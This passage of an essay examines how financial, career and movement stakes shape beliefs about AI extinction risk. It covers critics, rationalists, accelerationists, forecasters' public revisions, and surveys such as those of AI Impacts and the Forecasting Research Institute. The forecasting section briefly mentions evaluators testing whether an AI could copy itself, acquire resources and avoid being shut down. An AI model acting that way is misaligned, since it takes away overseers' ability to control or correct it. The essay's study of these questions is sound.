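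Other critics have cooperated with people who fear extinction without adopting their estimates of the risk. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who thinks language models are unreliable and overrated, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors responded with a statement objecting to the letter's focus on hypothetical risks. Narayanan, Kapoor and Deborah Raji, a researcher known for auditing commercial AI systems, all contributed to the first International AI Safety Report. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglected bias and fairness, so taking part evidently didn't give the critics control of the agenda. Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres also signed the 2026 statement against Anthropic.

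### The critics' reply

Critics can fairly object that an account of their careers does not address their arguments, and that having books to sell does not make those arguments weaker. Hanna and Bender think people who warn of extinction mistake fluent text for understanding. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, argues that if industry leaders really believed their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand them to governments.

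The timing also suggests that the critics are sincere. Bender argued in 2020 that language models trained only on text can't learn meaning, well before newspapers gave much coverage to extinction risk, and Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper that made a related point. Competition for attention can't have created those views. It could still help explain why some critics have revised them so little as the models have improved, although people also hold on to old views for reasons unrelated to their careers.

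People who fear extinction can raise the same objection. Critics who call the danger a marketing story are explaining their opponents' view by what those opponents stand to gain, and the 100 professors who signed the 2023 statement could reply that this ignores their arguments too.

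## Movements, public predictions and the cost of changing one's mind

People can lose a lot by changing their minds about AI, even if no grant or promotion depends on it. Someone whose friends all think the world is in danger, or all think that idea is absurd, risks losing some of them by disagreeing. Medical researchers dispute whether such ties count as conflicts of interest, but they can affect what people conclude. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for human-level AI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, he says he forgets exactly why, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people who expected it sooner. They may have given him good arguments, or he may have just got used to their dates.

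A movement also gives its members status and a sense of purpose. One effective altruist, who joined as Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX was collapsing, expresses anger at carelessness in the movement in the post *I need you to understand*, but still writes "we are the community that is all about being effective".

Fear of losing these things can keep a doubt hidden even if everyone shares it. Suppose ten members privately have the same doubt. The first will voice it unprompted, the second after one person has spoken, the third after two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second member instead waits for two others to speak, only the first ever does. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes such a cascade in September 2026, when people were "finally" admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. Its author wanted them to say so, and some of them may have only recently formed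 that view rather than hidden it.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the forum LessWrong. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, which Transformer calls a social and ideological movement as well as a philanthropic one. In a hostile account, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) cites a New York Times report that several of Anthropic's co-founders were strongly interested in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco. A member who decided that the risk from AI was negligible might have to tell friends, housemates or a spouse that they were wasting their careers.

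The movement rewards some kinds of dissent. In a 2007 essay, "The Importance of Saying 'Oops'", Yudkowsky told readers to admit a large mistake all at once instead of retreating in small steps. In 2022, effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays challenging its views on AI. Members also criticise their allies. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, asks Anthropic's staff to say in advance what evidence would make them leave. But the movement probably rewards dissent most when it uses probabilities and engages with the movement's own literature. A sociologist who thinks it is silly to estimate the probability of extinction is less likely to win a prize.

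Belonging to the movement can also damage a person's reputation outside it, especially since Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* criticizes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, for calling effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term" in Wired, although her husband co-founded one of its main funders. An executive who shares the movement's fears can therefore still have a reason to avoid its name.

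### Accelerationists

Marc Andreessen wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) as a creed, and dozens of its sentences begin "We believe". It lists "patron saints", including Guillaume Verdon under his pseudonym, Beff Jezos, and names "existential risk" among the ideas its enemies have used against technology. It calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had people not held it back, "a form of murder".

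A believer who raised his estimate of the risk might have to make that accusation against himself. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save, on average, 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The deaths caused and prevented are equal when the delay lowers that chance by 0.075 percentage points, so even a small change of mind about the risk, or about whether delay reduces it, can lead him to conclude that a campaign meant to save lives would cause more deaths than it prevented.

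Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), starts from a different premise. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), he and a pseudonymous co-author argue that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. They say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who accepts that need not see machines replacing humans as a catastrophe, so evidence that this was likely might not change their mind about building the machines.

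Much of e/acc's social life takes place on X, where members put the label in their usernames and mock "doomers" and "decels". A member who began to worry about AI risk would lose an audience and probably become a target of that mockery. The movement rewards attacks on regulators and on big labs that ask for regulation, which makes Verdon's signature on *The MisAnthropic Statement* less surprising. Members can also argue about which technologies to accelerate.

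### Justice-centred critics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping ideologies motivate the race to build human-level AI, and trace them to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, people who promise utopia through AI and people who warn that it could kill everyone belong to the same tradition.

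A critic who accepts this and then comes to fear extinction agrees with people her friends associate with eugenics. She may also feel that she is abandoning the workers and minorities the movement set out to defend. The movement rewards members who expose abuses by powerful companies, and it welcomes defectors from the other side. Torres, for example, once held the longtermist view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and later became one of longtermism's best-known critics.

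Defenders of the groups covered by the acronym TESCREAL reply that it lumps together people who disagree about most things, and that where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. In their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because engineers can't test it the way they test a tool with a defined purpose. Someone who expects a catastrophe could accept this argument, because it doesn't assume that the risk is low.

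### Different estimates within one movement

Members of the same movement often disagree about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky has implied a P(doom) above 95 per cent. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, put the risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have both written for LessWrong, argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 per cent.

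In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay calling for "d/acc", which would mainly speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. He wants rapid progress in general, but has put his P(doom) at around 10 per cent, close to Ord's figure.

On the left, Garrison Lovely argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2024 that socialists should take the risk of extinction seriously, because companies competing for profit are unlikely to build AI safely. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that humans could lose control of AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben wrote about the dangers of advanced AI in a 2019 book and signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in 2026. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2018, also signed the statement.

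The movement someone belongs to predicts which rules they want better than it predicts their P(doom).

### What a published number does to its author

People who publish a forecast risk embarrassment. Critics can say they were wrong the first time if they later change the number, and the forecast may still turn out to be wrong if they don't.

Forecasting contests try to reward honesty by scoring each prediction. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

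Suppose a forecaster has published the probability *s*₀ and now believes *b*. Stating a new figure *s* worsens her expected score by (*s* − *b*)². If changing the number also costs her some reputation, in proportion to the size of the change, she will choose *s* to minimise

(*s* − *b*)² + *k* × |*s* − *s*₀|,

where *k* measures how much revision hurts. If *k* is 0.2 and she has published 10 per cent, she won't change it when her belief rises to 15 per cent. If her belief rises to 40 per cent, she will say 30. So public numbers tend to stay still while small pieces of evidence accumulate, then jump, and even then not far enough.

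Scoring predictions works much less well for catastrophe itself. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 1 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, that is almost no evidence about who was right, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 99. If one does happen, there may be nobody alive to compare the forecasts. Forecasters therefore have to earn a reputation for accuracy by predicting what AI can do and when, and someone who is good at that could still be badly wrong about the danger.

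### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to an early forecast, his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, says that the post reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared.

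The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI systems that automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. The title gave only the most likely single year, but many readers took it as a confident prediction. If someone gives 20 per cent to 2027 and 15 per cent each to 2028 and 2029, with the rest spread over later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2029. The title used the earlier, more dramatic date, which probably helped the scenario spread.

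Lifland's post lists the median dates that he and Kokotajlo gave for human-level AI.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025 they moved their predicted dates later, which went against their interest because they had just published a famous scenario with an earlier year in its title. The press treated the change as a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said they were "backpedaling", and the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Lifland complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the change look bigger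 than it was.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By April their forecast dates were getting earlier again. Revising a forecast had become a source of pride, at least before an audience of rationalists, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

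On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident". But less than three months later, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days after that, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029.

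A change that large can be reasonable. Even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they now inferred from METR's report. Suppose they had been 90 per cent sure of that model and had given 10 per cent to a faster one that put the chance at 30 per cent. After seeing the speed-up, they should give the faster model

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45 per cent.

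The November revision is weaker evidence of their sincerity than the 2025 revisions, because it suited them. It vindicated the year in the title, and in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause. But they published the figure of under 4 per cent themselves, discussed why their model had failed and warned that their hurried analysis might contain errors.

### Sentinel and the November rush

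Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, also changed its date for superhuman AI, bringing it forward from 2031 to about 2028. By doing so, the group admitted that its previous date had been badly off. Sentinel depends on being early and reliable, so either a missed danger or a false alarm would hurt it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that in many of the November revisions people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. This fits the hypothetical forecaster who keeps her estimate too long and then changes it sharply. But Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

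The number of people who changed their minds is a poor measure of the evidence, because forecasters who rely on the same source add little to what one of them provides. Most of these people were reacting to one METR report, from which Anthropic had removed much of the detail, and many of them read each other.

### Scored against 18 months of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what AI had achieved by October. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had been among the slowest to anticipate AI's progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A strong forecasting record on elections and wars evidently didn't transfer well to AI, though this varied by question. The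 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts for when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that has long steered people towards AI safety, so his conclusion makes his own movement look good. But he includes his own forecasting failures. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. That month, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the kind of breakthrough to which Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance by December 2027.

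### Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus

Public sceptics also risk their reputations if they change their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said in January 2022 that language models wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, models could answer questions of this kind. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in language models being limited.

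Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Todd reports that in July 2025 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Marcus has been more accurate in his complaint that language models make things up, which even the best models still do.

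LeCun and Marcus disagree about how dangerous AI is. LeCun thinks engineers can build obedient machines, and has opposed regulating AI research. Marcus asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023 and signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. He thinks unreliable systems can do great harm, so he could admit that AI has become more capable without having to call it safer.

### Which came first, the judgement or the commitment

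A firm public position may distort a person's judgement, or it may reflect a judgement they had already made. Dates can help distinguish the two. In November 2020, before he joined OpenAI or founded the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030. Marcus was criticising neural networks in the 1990s, long before anyone paid him to comment on chatbots. Their later careers can't have created their original views, but could have affected how fast they revised them.

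A forecaster who takes everything into account shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she should make it now. Between 2021 and April 2025 Lifland moved his median five times, from 2060 to 2031, each time earlier. If each direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so this is a weak sign that he was updating too slowly. He says that in 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AI soon. If so, his resistance to a movement's influence may have made his forecasts worse.

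Kokotajlo's predicted dates moved earlier for years, then later through 2025, then earlier again. Someone determined to defend one position wouldn't have changed them this way, though each series of changes in the same direction could still mean he was somewhat slow to update. LeCun's record is harder to check this way because he has published few probabilities.

Marcus has made at least one prediction that others can score. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage therefore risked ten times as much as Marcus, and he comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91 per cent.

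## What surveys show about stakes and estimates of catastrophe

Kokotajlo, LeCun and Marcus are too few and too famous to show whether stakes affect the views of ordinary researchers. Surveys can reach thousands of people, but to test for an effect, they would have to record what each person stands to gain or lose separately from what that person believes. They would also need a way to tell whether the stake changed the belief or the belief led the person to the stake. Researchers have often measured beliefs about AI risk but have barely measured stakes.

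### How medical researchers tested for it

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about whether calcium-channel blockers, a common class of blood-pressure drug, were safe. Henry Stelfox and colleagues collected articles from the dispute, classified the authors by position, and asked them about their financial ties to drug companies. They published results for 69 authors in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998.

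| Author's position on the drugs | Tie to a maker of the drugs | Tie to a maker of competing drugs | Tie to any drug company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 53% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 37% | 43% |

Supporters of calcium-channel blockers were much more likely than critics to have ties to the drugs' makers. But they were also more likely to have ties to makers of competing drugs, which stood to gain if doctors stopped prescribing calcium-channel blockers, so loyalty to one product can't be the whole explanation. Some doctors may have been friendlier to the industry in general, or companies may have sought out doctors who already liked new drugs. Stelfox and colleagues measured ties and opinions only once, so they couldn't tell which came first.

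A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

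Selection could explain part of it, since companies may pay mainly for studies they expect to go well. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Selection explains this less easily, because the comparison is between each study's conclusions and its own results. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI catastrophe, because there are no trial results to check people's conclusions against.

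### AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers

The largest comparison of industry with academia comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15 per cent of those contacted. AI Impacts paid them $50 each and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

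Each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause the question named | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

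People in industry and academia both gave a median of 5 per cent. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, both groups also gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 5 per cent. Industry researchers gave "extremely good" outcomes a median of 12.75 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among academics.

If working in industry made researchers play down the danger a lot, this survey should have shown it. But it could easily have missed an effect confined to frontier labs. "Industry" includes people at carmakers and banks, who would lose little from a pause in frontier AI, while many academics have received money from technology companies. Suppose a tenth of the industry group worked at frontier labs and their stakes lowered their answers by 5 percentage points. The industry average would fall by only half a point. Individual answers to the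 first question had a standard deviation of 23 points, according to an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). With, say, 300 respondents from industry and 1,000 from academia, the standard error of the difference would be

23 × √(1/300 + 1/1000) ≈ 1.5 points,

which is three times the effect.

Medians can also hide differences between groups, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 45 per cent of a group put the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, 20 per cent put it at exactly 5 per cent and 35 per cent put it higher, the median is 5 per cent. The median is the same in a group where 35 per cent answer below 5 per cent, 20 per cent answer exactly 5 per cent and 45 per cent answer higher.

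### Who answered AI Impacts

Only 15 per cent of the people invited to take the survey responded, so the views of the other 85 per cent could in principle change any result. For example, about 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The share among everyone invited would be 9 per cent if none of the non-respondents held that view, and 94 per cent if all of them did.

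Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives good reasons to think the truth is closer to the published figure. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they disliked the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 per cent said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them only a little, or hardly at all, gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure.

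These checks are less reassuring about the comparison of industry with academia. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. If lab employees with the most to lose were the least willing to answer, their absence could hide an effect. AI Impacts said it would anonymise the results, but it invited people through private links sent by email, and a cautious employee might have worried that someone could trace her answer.

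AI Impacts has its own stakes. Its surveys were funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors fear an AI catastrophe and own shares in Anthropic. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents, so her team has little reason to please funders. The questions and anonymised data are also public, which makes it harder to bias the results unnoticed. But the easy funding suggests that donors amplify concern about extinction, since those who worry about it will pay for surveys on it and few other people have paid for one this large.

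The earlier AI Impacts surveys gave similar medians. The 2022 survey had 738 participants and a response rate of 17 per cent, and its medians for the first two extinction questions were also 5 and 10 per cent. The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5 per cent in 2016, before most of today's AI fortunes were made. The similar medians are only weak evidence that rising wealth didn't change the field's overall view, because each survey reached different people and AI itself changed a great deal.

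All these figures are now out of date. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three years. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon".

### Safety researchers compared with everyone else

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers, other academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. Despite the paper's title, he compared the groups by their agreement with statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), not by their P(doom).

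| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
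| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were less worried than academics on the first three statements and more worried on the last three. The two groups gave almost the same answers on the remaining statements, which were about the moral status of AI, whether current methods can produce human-level AI, and whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

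The groups were also small. Judging by Field's percentages, they included 57 academics, 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. That is only 79 of the 111 respondents, apparently because many didn't reach the question about their work. On whether the risks are overstated, academics and industry differed by 0.30 points, less than the standard error of about 0.36. Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.70 points, more than three standard errors despite the small groups.

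That large gap doesn't show that a career in AI safety makes people more worried. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge for people who want to reduce risks from AI, and people who think AI is harmless seldom apply. Field was a fellow there too, and the fellowship paid for the study.

Other surveys of people in AI safety have the same selection problem. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems not doing what their operators intended was 30 per cent. At a summit for leaders of the field in February 2026, 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is five times the median AI Impacts found among published researchers, but people who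 go to such a summit usually already believe the risk is serious.

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, acknowledges that his sample was biased, since all 17 safety experts he interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. They still disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. Seven more or less accepted the usual story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out some of the most worried people in the field.

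### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute pays people to make predictions and explain them, so they have more reason to think than people answering a quick questionnaire. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent the summer and early autumn of 2022 estimating risks and trying to persuade each other, according to an account co-written by Bridget Williams. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

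| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The people whose careers depended most on existential risk gave the highest estimate, as one would expect if careers influenced beliefs. But there were only about 15 of them, and the intervals for the three groups of experts overlap. Experts on nuclear and biological risks, whose jobs don't depend on AI being dangerous, gave almost the same figure as experts on AI.

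Membership of a movement may matter more than job title. The tournament's organisers reported that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, and it rests on a method that relies heavily on how often similar things have happened. That method tends to give low estimates for something that has never happened.

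In spring 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, mostly experts, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. Neither group changed its estimate much, and at the end the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent and the concerned group at 20 per cent.

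The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer. One of the best candidates was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups almost agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how quickly the world can change. Money or loyalty could still influence someone's view of that, but it would be odd for either to affect forecasts for this century so much more than forecasts for the next thousand years.

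The tournament and the collaboration also predate most of the recent progress. The institute's newer project started in June 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for AI Impacts' survey. In the first three rounds, the institute saw no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But those rounds covered AI progress, its use in science and its adoption, not catastrophe.

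In a later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. If the institute split the answers by employer, they could provide a much more current comparison of industry with academia.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

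Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. For the survey, they had to assume that companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 people who studied or worked at a university and the 64 who didn't.

We can learn very little about stakes from this. The 25 included four undergraduates and four university staff, and the 64 included 13 retired people. Neither group had an obvious financial interest in AI that the other lacked. All of them had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, so academics who found that idea ridiculous mostly didn't attend.

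The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable gap. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 28 × √(1/25 + 1/64) ≈ 6.6 points. A survey of this size would then find a significant difference only about one time in three, even if the true average for academics in that audience were 10 points lower. Soares also has a stake in the study, since he wants people to take the risk seriously and its main result is that they do so more after listening to him.

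### Arguments, age and wording

Groups with different stakes also differ in what they have read. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the danger may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. They also report that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. This is inconsistent with the 5 per cent median they report for the same group elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the difference is doubtful.

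Students show a similar pattern. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40 per cent agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, and that those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. This may be because the class made them more concerned, or because students who were already concerned chose to take it.

Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that AIs would seek power whatever their goals, were less likely to call the risks overstated. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

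Experiments can separate the two explanations, and their results depend on the audience. Field gave respondents one of four short passages at random, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages clearly changed anyone's views. At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The estimates of the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration barely changed in eight weeks. Arguments seem to affect newcomers most, so a survey that compares lab employees with other programmers would have to allow for how much each group had already heard.

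Age and background matter less, but they can still distort a comparison between labs and universities. In the AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 48 per cent of those with 20 or more years in their field. The median estimate for extinction was 10 per cent among people who had studied in Asia and 5 per cent among those who had studied in North America and Europe. If labs employ younger people than universities do, or more people from Asia, their staff could appear more worried for reasons unrelated to their stakes.

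The wording of the question can have a bigger effect than any of these. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the AI Impacts respondents asked about losing control gave a median of 10 per cent, while those asked about AI in general gave 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Their answers were much lower when they saw the odds of other unlikely events.

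We therefore cannot infer anything about stakes from a difference of a few points between two surveys unless both used the same wording. Even then, agreement can vary with the audience. Kestin and Soares report that 70 per cent of American voters supported the statement on extinction in a 2023 poll, as did 93 per cent of the Harvard audience before the talk began.

### A survey that would test for an effect

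None of these studies reports asking people whether they owned shares in AI companies or who funded their research. Surveys of authors at machine learning conferences also leave out sociologists and linguists in the debate, such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, and nobody seems to have surveyed venture investors about extinction risk.

A better survey would include questions about the rough value of respondents' AI shares, how much of it had vested and what fraction of their wealth it made up. It would also cover who paid for their work, whether those funders owned AI shares, and whether the respondents had published a prediction. Everyone would answer the same question about catastrophe, in at least two wordings.

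To detect self-censorship, survey researchers could promise anonymity to a random half of the people who agreed to take part and publish the other half's answers with their names. If lab employees gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe when named and people without a stake didn't, fear of the employer would be a likely reason.

Lab employees might not believe a promise of anonymity, but survey researchers have had a way around that since the 1960s. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she tells the truth. Nobody who sees a "yes" can know what it means. But if 70 per cent of employees say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the true share is

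(0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40 per cent.

The coin adds noise, so in this example the survey would need about 3.5 times as many people to be as precise as one with a direct question.

It is harder to tell whether financial stakes change people's views or people with certain views acquire those stakes, because researchers can't assign shares at random. They can instead study differences in wealth that come mostly from luck. A grant of Anthropic shares worth $500,000 in March 2025 would have grown to almost $8 million by May 2026, ignoring dilution. Someone hired for the same job shortly after a big rise in the company's valuation would have gained far less. Comparing people hired just before and just after such a rise would reduce the risk that the early employees were more committed to begin with. A safety funder could similarly compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly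 missed one.

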